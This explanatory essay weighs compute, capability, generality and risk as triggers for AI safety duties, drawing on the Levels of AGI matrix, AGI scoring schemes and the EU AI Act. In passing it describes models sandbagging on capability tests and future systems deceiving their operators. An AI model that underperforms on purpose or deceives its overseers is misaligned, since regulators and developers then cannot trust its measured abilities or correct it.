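# What AI capability tiers should measure when they trigger safety duties

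## What a capability tier does and how to judge the axis behind it

A capability tier is a class in an ordered ranking of AI systems by what they can do, or by what their operators have set them up to do. Company policies, some laws and many proposals attach safety duties to tiers. A safety duty is something a developer or deployer must do or refrain from because of a system's tier, such as submitting it to outside testers, guarding it against theft, reporting to a regulator or holding back its release. A duty's trigger is the condition that brings it into force. The axis is the property used to rank the systems, and the choice of axis determines which duties apply to which systems.

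### From measurement to duty

Capability tiers sort AI systems by measured capability, and a system's tier determines which safety duties apply. For example, a rule could be that if a model can guide a person without laboratory training through making a known biological weapon, its developer must protect the model against theft and may not release it until safeguards block that help. To apply the rule, testers could give novices a planning task with and without the model, then compare the difference in their performance with a threshold set beforehand.

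Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would let a developer proceed if the model falls below such a line, or if it lies above the line and adequate safety measures are in place. One reason they give for fixing limits early is that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an Oxford research group, want developers to repeat the sorting from before training until after release, so a system's tier can change.

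Testers can examine either a model or a system, and the two may fall into different tiers. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model plus its software, tools, safeguards and permissions. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that there is no agreed boundary between the two terms and ask regulators to set one. The distinction matters because developers now connect models to "harnesses", software such as Codex and Claude Code that lets a model operate a computer, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. A rule about the model leaves out the harness, and one about the system needs review each time the harness changes. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, settled the question for safeguards. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a model could meet the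 order's definition of a dual-use model even if users received it with safeguards against the dangerous uses.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish triggers by the quantity they are based on. A compute threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP; the American order used 10²⁶. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, as in the rule about novices and biological weapons. A risk threshold is based on the estimated likelihood and severity of a harm. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

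Some of these quantities are more directly related to harm than others. Training compute correlates with a model's loss (its error on the data it learns to predict), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Heim and Koessler stress that none of these correlations is perfect, and the errors compound. If, for illustration, each correlation were 0.8, the relationships were linear and compute were related to risk only through these links, compute would correlate with risk at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, while capability would correlate with it at 0.8. Koessler and colleagues therefore treat compute as a crude early filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look, and capability as the better proxy and the key trigger for safety measures.

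Capability is still a proxy for risk, because the harm a capable model does also depends on how many malicious people can and would use it and on how well society has prepared. Risk thresholds account for all of these factors. Koessler and colleagues prefer them in principle, but do not think anyone can yet estimate the risk well enough to rely on the result. Past incidents are few, so estimates depend heavily on modelling and expert judgment. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues recommend defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and then making decisions mainly on capability. Industry practice matches at least the last step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a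 brief from a body of AI developers, calls capability thresholds the most common type in company frameworks and an effective compromise.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) disagrees with this ranking and makes compute the main trigger, arguing that tests of a model cannot account for every risk it might pose. This is a good objection to tests for particular dangers, since testers find only what they look for. But a compute threshold does not identify the dangers those tests miss either. It covers every large model, dangerous or not, and the paper acknowledges that better training methods would soon make any fixed threshold out of date. The argument supports using compute as a broad filter more than as a guide to which duties should apply.

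### Four candidate axes

A rule based on what an AI system can do has to specify which aspect it measures. Performance is how well a system does a task, usually compared with skilled people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do to a given standard. Autonomy is how much it does without a person directing, approving or checking it. Affordances are the tools, permissions, connections and resources available to it in a given setting.

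A model might write software better than most professional programmers but draft contracts badly and be unable to plan a chemistry experiment. Its performance at programming is high, but its generality is low. More training on contracts and chemistry could raise its generality without changing its programming score. Its autonomy can mean either what it is able to do alone or what it is allowed to do alone. It may be able to finish a week's project unaided, even though the company using it requires an engineer to approve every change. Its affordances depend on the setting. In a chat window, it can only return text for someone to copy. With a terminal, internet access and the password to a customer database, the same model can do damage directly without being any more skilled.

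### Six tests of a trigger axis

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest record of what experts want from a threshold. In autumn 2024 the researchers asked 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The statement that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors had the highest mean, at 1.56. "Future-proof" averaged 1.47, "enforceable" 1.46 and "justified" 1.42, but "numerical" averaged only 0.62. The questionnaire had no question on whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the results may overstate support for them. In a parallel public consultation with 45 participants, 14 raised deployment context and user reach as possible metrics and 11 raised autonomy.

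Heim and Koessler also list useful features of a regulatory metric, and their list overlaps a good deal with the survey's. Together, the two lists suggest six tests. A good trigger axis should rise with expected harm, be measurable before the harm is possible, be measurable reliably, be checkable by outsiders, be hard to game, and stay valid after release.

An axis that does not rise with expected harm, which is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its size, catches harmless systems and misses dangerous ones. For example, specialised biological design tools generally take about a hundred times less compute to train than general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, so a compute threshold set for general-purpose models misses them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds capability poorly suited to risks that a model's performance alone does not reveal. Some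 mismatch is unavoidable because most risks vary continuously and a tier boundary is a sudden cutoff, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes.

A duty can begin only once somebody knows that it applies. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists and count its users only after release. A duty to guard a model against theft during training therefore cannot depend on tests of the finished model. Caputo and colleagues would use forecasts based on a planned model's compute, data and architecture to give it a preliminary tier. Heim and Koessler consider capability forecasts still highly unreliable, which gives compute an advantage at this stage.

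Reliability means that two competent testers should assign a system to the same tier, but with capability tests they may not. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the results a great deal, and failing to find a capability does not prove its absence. In a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer concedes that no fixed set of metrics can currently settle which tier a system belongs in, and leaves the decision to expert deliberation inside the company. Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers, margins sized to the likely measurement error, so that a borderline system is not mistakenly placed in the laxer tier.

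Outsiders need to be able to check the result because companies that assess themselves may choose the answer that suits them. The California report describes an AI policy in New York that let regulated firms decide for themselves whether the rules covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which an observer cannot tell an exempt firm from one that is ignoring the law. Sources disagree about which axes outsiders can check. Heim and Koessler rate compute as easy to verify, since the companies that rent out computing hardware can confirm the total without seeing the model or its data. The California report expresses less confidence in this, and notes that outsiders may be able to reproduce a developer's evaluation results. What outsiders can check probably depends on their access. Any customer can retest a model on public sale, but when a company keeps a model inside its own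 data centres, outsiders can neither confirm the compute nor reproduce the evaluations without the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

Gaming becomes a worry once money depends on a measurement. Survey respondents agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds (1.54) and that thresholds are vulnerable to Goodhart's Law (1.20), the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is fairly hard to game, because a developer who cuts it ordinarily gets a weaker model. Capability scores are easier to game. A developer can choose lenient tests, or build a model that does badly on the tests while keeping the skill, and a model may itself underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that when one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable trigger,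 its competitors come under pressure to match it.

After a model's release, fine-tuning and better surrounding software can improve it by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, according to figures that Heim and Koessler cite. Caputo and colleagues want companies and regulators to consider re-examining released systems after gains like these, and also when the threat changes, for example when someone discovers a new way past the safeguards. The metric used to set a tier can also become outdated. American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. *Legal Considerations* recounts that commercial machines soon passed the threshold, the government raised it repeatedly, and the metric itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expects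 AI metrics to become outdated faster, perhaps within a year. The survey used "future-proof" to mean frequently updated, and California has put that idea into law. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must review the state's definition of a "frontier model" every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify.

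These tests conflict because the quantities that are easiest to measure tend to track risk least well. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a crude measure should trigger only light or provisional duties, with heavier duties reserved for more exact measures. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold might then have to notify a regulator and test the model, and the results would determine whether it needs further safeguards.

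### When a description becomes a trigger

Some well-known tier schemes began as descriptions. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote the Levels of AGI paper to chart progress, and the engineering body SAE International created its levels of driving automation as a common vocabulary. A rough boundary does little damage in a description, because placing a system one level too high misleads readers only slightly and the next edition can correct it. When the boundary triggers a safety duty, a misplaced system means that a company pays for testing and security it does not need, or that a dangerous system is exempt from safeguards it does need. The duty also gives people a reason to contest the boundary, which few had when it was only a label.

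When a rule is vague, a company unsure whether it is covered may overcomply out of caution, or undercomply by mistake and face a penalty, and a court must still answer yes or no. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) tests existing definitions of artificial intelligence against six requirements for a legal definition: it must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it must be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Descriptive definitions that had served computer scientists for decades clearly met only the flexibility requirement. Many of them include game-playing programs that need no regulation. A definition based on success at achieving goals also excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. A tier scheme that ranked cars by driving skill alone would similarly put that car near the bottom, where the duties are lightest.

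## Performance: how well a system does compared with people

The best-known scheme for ranking AI systems by skill comes from Google DeepMind. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) wanted to replace the single goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks, with a series of levels. They first released the paper, better known as Levels of AGI, in 2023 and revised it in September 2025.

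### The Levels of AGI matrix

The scheme is a matrix. Its rows rank performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly limited set of tasks, from general ones, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks and learn new skills. Most rows use percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system at the 90th percentile for English writing does better than 90% of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

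| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
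| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

The placements date from 2023, and Morris and colleagues call them approximate because no standard set of tests exists. The ladder is still in use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reproduces its percentiles.

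A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. The language models of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they count as Emerging AGI. The matrix also lists them under Competent Narrow AI for the few tasks they did well. This double entry is easy to misread, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the paper as rating current systems Competent narrow AI and not AGI at any level. A law that used the matrix would have to specify which entry counts.

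### Principles and expected risks

Morris and colleagues derive the levels from six principles for defining AGI. A definition should focus on capabilities rather than internal processes, on both generality and performance, on cognitive rather than physical tasks, on potential rather than deployment, on tasks that people value in real life, and on the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint.

The principle "Focus on Potential, not Deployment" matters most for triggering safety duties. A system qualifies if it can do the tasks to the required standard, even if nobody has released it. Morris and colleagues adopted this principle because release depends on legal, social and safety questions that have little to do with skill. It also lets a safety duty begin before the public has access to the system.

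The principle also applies to systems that most people cannot operate well. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users struggle to write good prompts. A safety tier should probably use the higher rating, because someone intent on misuse can learn to write good prompts or buy them from online marketplaces.

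Two of the other principles are less suited to triggering safety duties. One leaves out physical tasks, which makes sense for a definition of AGI, but physical skill matters a great deal in an armed drone. The other favours tasks that people value, and these are not always the ones that reveal danger. Morris and colleagues lean towards adding tests of deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry, though they worry that a public test would help malicious developers train for those abilities.

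Morris and colleagues expect the risks to change from level to level. Below Expert AGI, and for every narrow system, they expect most risk to come from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. Expert AGI would bring job losses and economic disruption, but fewer errors in carrying out tasks. Many of the concerns about human extinction belong to the top two levels, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. If this is right, moving up a level should change which duties apply as well as how strict they are. They present their account of the risks as a sketch, and say each level's risks still need a fuller analysis.

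### The case for performance as the trigger

The argument for using performance rests on the claims that a system must be competent to cause serious harm and that developers can test competence before release. If both are true, it seems to follow that duties should become stricter as competence rises.

Deliberate harm takes competence. A criminal gains little from a model that writes broken code, and a system working against its operators would need to plan well. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) add in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that planning a biological attack or a cyberattack usually takes a combination of reasoning, coding and subject knowledge.

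Accidents are different, because people sometimes rely on systems that do a task badly. Even strong models make erratic mistakes. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic divided the errors of leading reasoning models into consistent ones, as if the model were pursuing a wrong goal, and incoherent ones. As tasks became harder and the reasoning longer, incoherent errors made up a larger share of the total. The jaggedness paper, which studies models with very uneven abilities, describes a related danger: a model that excels at coding or science but judges context poorly, and so pursues a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. A trigger based on the coding score alone would miss the poor judgement that makes the model's coding ability dangerous.

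Developers can test competence before release, but the tests can understate it. In one example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models became much better at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work step by step. A tester who had not tried that prompt would have underestimated them. The report also warns that particular abilities can appear suddenly while overall performance rises steadily. Such jumps are a bigger problem for forecasts than for tests of a finished model, as long as someone thinks to test for the ability.

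Safeguards can lower a score too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an earlier version of Fable refused 9% of the questions on one difficult exam and scored 53%. If the graders marked every refusal as wrong, the model was right on 58% of the questions it attempted. Fable's rank against other models also fell significantly when testers scored refusals as failures. Someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards, so a tier that triggers security duties should depend on tests without them.

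Morris and colleagues also let testers show that a system falls short of a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. This is a sensible guard against premature claims of AGI, but a company could use it to escape safety duties by looking for failures. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that performance definitions let the party making the claim choose the tasks. Its concern is that companies will pick favourable tasks to claim AGI, whereas companies facing safety duties would have an incentive to pick tasks their systems fail.

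*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a later attempt to define levels by test scores, would make this problem worse. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and a system's score for each family is its lowest score on any test in that family. To reach a level, the system must pass a threshold in every family. A model that did very well on everything except social interaction would therefore stay in a low tier, however well it could attack computer networks.

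### Superhuman and mostly harmless

Even if both claims always held, high performance at a task would not always justify strict duties. Morris and colleagues place Stockfish, a free chess program, at the Superhuman level. They also place AlphaFold there, because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists can. They put ChatGPT four levels lower. If duties depended on performance level alone, Stockfish would need the strictest testing and security, and ChatGPT would need very little.

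AlphaFold is the less clear-cut of the two, since knowledge of proteins could in principle help someone do harm. But it performs only one step, and a person has to choose the protein and do the rest of the work. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, given protein-design tools and no human help, matched or beat skilled human operators and carried out all the tasks a scientist would normally do. Mythos 5 seems to merit stricter duties than AlphaFold alone because of the range of work it can do and the tools it can use, neither of which the performance row records.

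Defenders of performance as a measure can reply that only performance on dangerous tasks should count. That would exclude chess but include finding software vulnerabilities. The reply works, but it means that the list of dangerous tasks mostly determines which systems trigger safety duties, and the performance tiers only provide a scale for measuring skill at those tasks.

Human performance percentiles may not suit safety triggers. A model that matches the median trained virologist, and so counts as Competent, offers that virologist little but may give a novice most of the knowledge they lacked. A further rise from the 90th to the 99th percentile might then add little to the novice's chances of causing harm, if they are held back by a lack of laboratory practice. Morris and colleagues chose their percentiles to chart progress, and nothing ties them to the points at which harm becomes more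 likely.

A list also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of, and overall performance may still be useful for detecting these. The jaggedness paper treats a general system's level as a floor, with stronger abilities as spikes above it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a rising floor makes dangerous spikes more likely, so regulators could treat it as an early warning. This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis and call for research on how such measures relate to real risks.

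### Who the comparison group is

Morris and colleagues do not always use their own comparison group. Their Expert level requires a system to outperform 90% of people who are skilled at the task, but they rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. That is a lower standard, since most people draw badly.

Other researchers compare AI with different groups of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there.

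The choice can move a system into another tier. The jaggedness paper measures performance with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a model is above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

One of its examples is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 15-question contest for strong high-school students. The human average was 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above that average. If human scores follow a normal curve, that is about the 98th percentile, or Expert on the ladder. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25, which is the 98.9th percentile by the same calculation. The Exceptional level would start at about 14.38, roughly an eighth of a question higher. Compared with a sample of all adults, few of whom could solve many of these problems,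 both models would probably be Exceptional.

Testers must also decide what help the people may have. *Levels of AGI* leaves this open but suggests comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the AI. Existing benchmarks follow no common rule. In the comparisons collected in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the baseline for diagnosing difficult medical cases is general physicians without a search engine. For a set of office tasks and another of household tasks, the human score is set at 100%, on the assumption that people do such things routinely. Testers cannot calculate a percentile from an assumed score, because it contains no information about how people differ.

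For a safety duty, the most relevant comparison is often between what an attacker could do with the model and what they could do without it. A trial in which novices attempt a task with and without the model measures this difference directly, without having to place the model at a percentile of human performance.

### Beyond the best human

The Superhuman level has no upper limit, so a system that already beats everyone stays at that level however much it improves. Today's Stockfish would share a tier with a far stronger successor. This hardly matters in chess but matters more for general systems, because Morris and colleagues expect many of the most extreme risks at the top of the scale, where the scheme stops distinguishing between systems.

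It is also hard to establish that a system "outperforms 100% of humans", because testers are unlikely to have recruited the best person alive. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify, and they would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile of their sample. Specialised skills make this harder because few people have them. If testers recruited 50 virologists at random, the chance that none of them belonged to the top 1% of their field would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

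A z-score can keep rising after a model passes the best human, but one enormous score can outweigh the rest of the model's profile. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest a cap, for example at three standard deviations, though they admit that the cap is somewhat arbitrary. A model four standard deviations above the human average would then get the same score as one forty above it. If no person can do the task, there is no human average, but testers could rate systems against each other, as chess ratings do with players. Such a scale has no upper limit, but a regulator would still have to work out at what rating a system becomes dangerous.

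### How long a benchmark lasts

*Levels of AGI* does not include a benchmark, so anyone who wanted to use it in a rule would have to supply the tests. Such tests have been becoming outdated quickly. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 experts, because leading models already scored above 90% on older exams. When they published it in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8.0%, by OpenAI's o1. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 raised the record to 53%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

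The two scores exaggerate the improvement somewhat. Phan and colleagues rejected questions that existing models could answer, so the first scores were low partly by design. Still, a tier boundary such as 50% looked remote in early 2025, and the leading model had passed it less than two years later. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

A trigger that marks the start of a danger should apply to every model that crosses it, however many there are. Humanity's Last Exam was not designed to identify such a point. Its rules excluded questions about weapons of mass destruction, and Phan and colleagues say that a high score would not by itself show an ability to do research autonomously. A regulator who set the trigger at a score of 50% would be basing it on how hard the questions seemed at the time, and would soon have to choose another.

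Higher tiers also need tests that leave room for scores to rise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models already outperform experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives a score of 94% and adds that Anthropic considers the test saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a statistical study, found that a benchmark's age and number of questions affected saturation most consistently, while task format made no strong difference. Changing from multiple choice to written answers may therefore do little to delay saturation.

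Developers may stop publishing scores on a benchmark once it is saturated, meaning that leading models all score near the maximum. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, two tests that were once standard. Saturation may explain their absence, but the paper notes that developers may also omit scores because of cost or strategy. A rule tied to a named benchmark would therefore have to require developers to keep running it.

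Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding new tasks. This would postpone saturation, but a score of 60% on this year's questions might not show the same ability as 60% on last year's. If testers also give each new set of questions to a comparable group of people, they can use percentiles to compare a model's standing across years, at least until it outscores everyone in the group.

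Burnell and colleagues have gone furthest towards building such tests. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would test each with several kinds of task. The questions would stay private so that developers could not train on them, and an independent party would audit the tasks and results. Each system's profile would show the percentage of people it outperforms in each faculty.

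Many of the tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in tests of attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition, and Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public contest to design tests for five abilities. Researchers also do not yet know how a weakness in one faculty affects what a system can do in practice. Until they do, a regulator could use a profile of a system's faculties to compare it with people, but would have little basis for deciding which percentile in memory or reasoning should trigger a safety duty.

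## Generality: how many kinds of task a system can do

A regulator could also count how many kinds of task a system does well enough, without ranking it on any of them. To turn generality into a number, testers can calculate a share:

generality = weight of the tasks passed / weight of all the tasks

Someone has to choose the tasks, their weights and the pass mark, and each choice can change the result. Suppose a language model passes tests in nine of ten domains, including mathematics, but fails in long-term memory.

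| Scoring rule | Domains passed | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Ten domains, equal weights, pass mark of 50% | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Mathematics split into five domains, and the model passes them all | 13 of 14 | 93% |
| Five physical domains added, and the model fails them all | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| Long-term memory given half the total weight | 9 of 10 | 50% |
| Pass mark raised to 80%, which three of the nine miss | 6 of 10 | 60% |

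The model is the same in every row. A safety duty that began at 75% would apply under the first two rules but not the others.

The choice of tasks matters more when a model's abilities are uneven. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model was right 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. A task list that included olympiad problems but not clock reading would have made the models of that time look more general than they were.

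### What the Levels of AGI leave open

Morris and colleagues do not settle which tasks count towards the general column of their matrix. They doubt that anyone could list everything a sufficiently general system can do, which is one reason they propose a "living benchmark".

They also don't settle what share of the tasks is enough. The word "most" in their definition could mean 51%. Elsewhere they expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They mention 90% only as an example of a rule they hesitate to set.

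Morris and colleagues also leave open whether a system must always pass tests of learning new tasks to count as general. They call this ability essential, because no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance, and they include it in their description of the general column. A safety trigger has good reason to test for it, since a system that keeps learning after release may pick up skills that its testers never saw. Requiring it is riskier, because a system that could do almost everything else would then count as narrow. The same problem arises with knowing when to ask a person for help, which they also associate with generality. A system without this ability is more dangerous, but requiring it would exempt that system from the safety duties.

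### Ten domains and one score

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. The paper scores generality as a percentage, with 100% meaning AGI. It draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. The paper divides cognition into ten domains worth 10% each, and divides each domain into weighted parts. Within reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4% and planning 1%.

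| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

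These totals add up partial marks rather than counting the domains passed. GPT-5 would pass five of the ten domains if a pass required half of a domain's marks, and nine if it required 30%.

The list could have been longer. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a standard version of the theory, which has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. It notes that Hendrycks and his co-authors left out six physical or sensory abilities. If those six were added at equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero on all of them, its total would fall from 57% to about 36%.

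*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the total weight to a single sensory and motor domain, so a model with no marks in that domain and full marks in all the others would score 50%.

The method of averaging matters just as much. An ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, and Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could look general while failing completely at memory. GPT-5's ordinary average is 58%. Fourati recalculates it as 16% using the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and so penalises weak domains, and as zero using the harmonic mean, which penalises them more. Fourati's own measure averages over a range of these methods and gives 24%.

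Even the 16% depends on how Fourati handles zero scores. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Using a thousandth of full marks instead would have given about 31%.

Penalising weak domains makes more sense for judging whether an AI matches the human mind than for triggering safety duties, because a model with no long-term memory could still be very good at finding software vulnerabilities. A developer could also lower its model's score without making the model safer. For example, removing GPT-5's ability to process sound would lower its total to 51%.

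Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They describe their weights as one of many reasonable choices, warn that the total score can mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile. They also expect different graders to reach different scores. Such disagreement is acceptable in a research debate but awkward if the score determines a company's legal duties.

Fixing the list of domains in advance still has an advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that nobody can then quietly shorten the list after seeing a system's results, so a system cannot pass by excelling on a favourable selection. It also notes that the ten domains measure coverage, not whether a system copes with unfamiliar conditions.

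### Newer measures

The models of 2026 have no official total. As of August, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. On an index of overall capability published by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, scored 162.5. That is a clear rise, but a single index number does not show how many kinds of task the newer model can do.

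Google DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, uses a different list of ten faculties. It has separate faculties for learning, metacognition and social cognition, but none for mathematics or for reading and writing. Social cognition is one of the ten faculties, whereas *A Definition of AGI* gives 2% to understanding other people's mental states and spreads the rest of social skill across other domains. *A Definition of AGI* also makes speed a full domain, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately from the faculties.

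Burnell and colleagues do not combine the faculties into one score. They expect a system with a significant weakness in any faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, so they look for strength across the whole profile. Their published profiles show hypothetical systems, and how real models would compare is not yet known.

### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

Generality already triggers legal duties in the European Union. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many other products. Providers of these models must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and document the models for regulators and for businesses that build on them. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. Only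 general-purpose models can be classified as having systemic risk, which brings heavier duties.

The Act has no task list or pass mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that a precise list of tasks is not feasible. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Language matters because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

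This criterion is only indicative, and the European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality. A model that can do only a few things is not general-purpose, even if it meets the criterion. For example, a speech transcription model that produces text and took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would still fall outside the definition. In exceptional cases, a model can qualify without meeting the criterion if it can do a wide enough range of tasks.

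According to *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the draft set the compute figure at 10²² FLOP and described benchmarks as "too immature" to classify models reliably. The Commission later raised the figure tenfold after deciding that its smaller example models, which universities and non-profits had trained for research, did not represent the models the law should cover.

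*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, proposes measuring generality directly. It starts with 14 cognitive abilities and keeps four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Each test question has a rating for how much of each ability it demands. A model's level in an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

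This is a more direct test than counting FLOP, but Burden and colleagues say a different selection of abilities may be defensible, and they don't set pass marks. The four abilities don't include metacognition, which was among the original 14 and which Morris and colleagues consider a prerequisite for generality.

### Why breadth might justify safety duties

One argument for using generality as a trigger is that a harmful project can have many steps, and a general system may be able to help with all of them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes a biological attack as a chain of seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and an attacker has to succeed at every one.

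Suppose someone who already intends harm has six steps left and a 50% chance of completing each, independent of the others. The chance of completing all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. A specialised tool that raised the chance to 90% on four of the steps would bring the total to 0.9⁴ × 0.5², or about 16%. A general system that raised it to 90% on all six would bring the total to 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Real steps are not independent, and a model cannot supply a laboratory or materials, so these figures only illustrate why help with the other two steps can matter so much.

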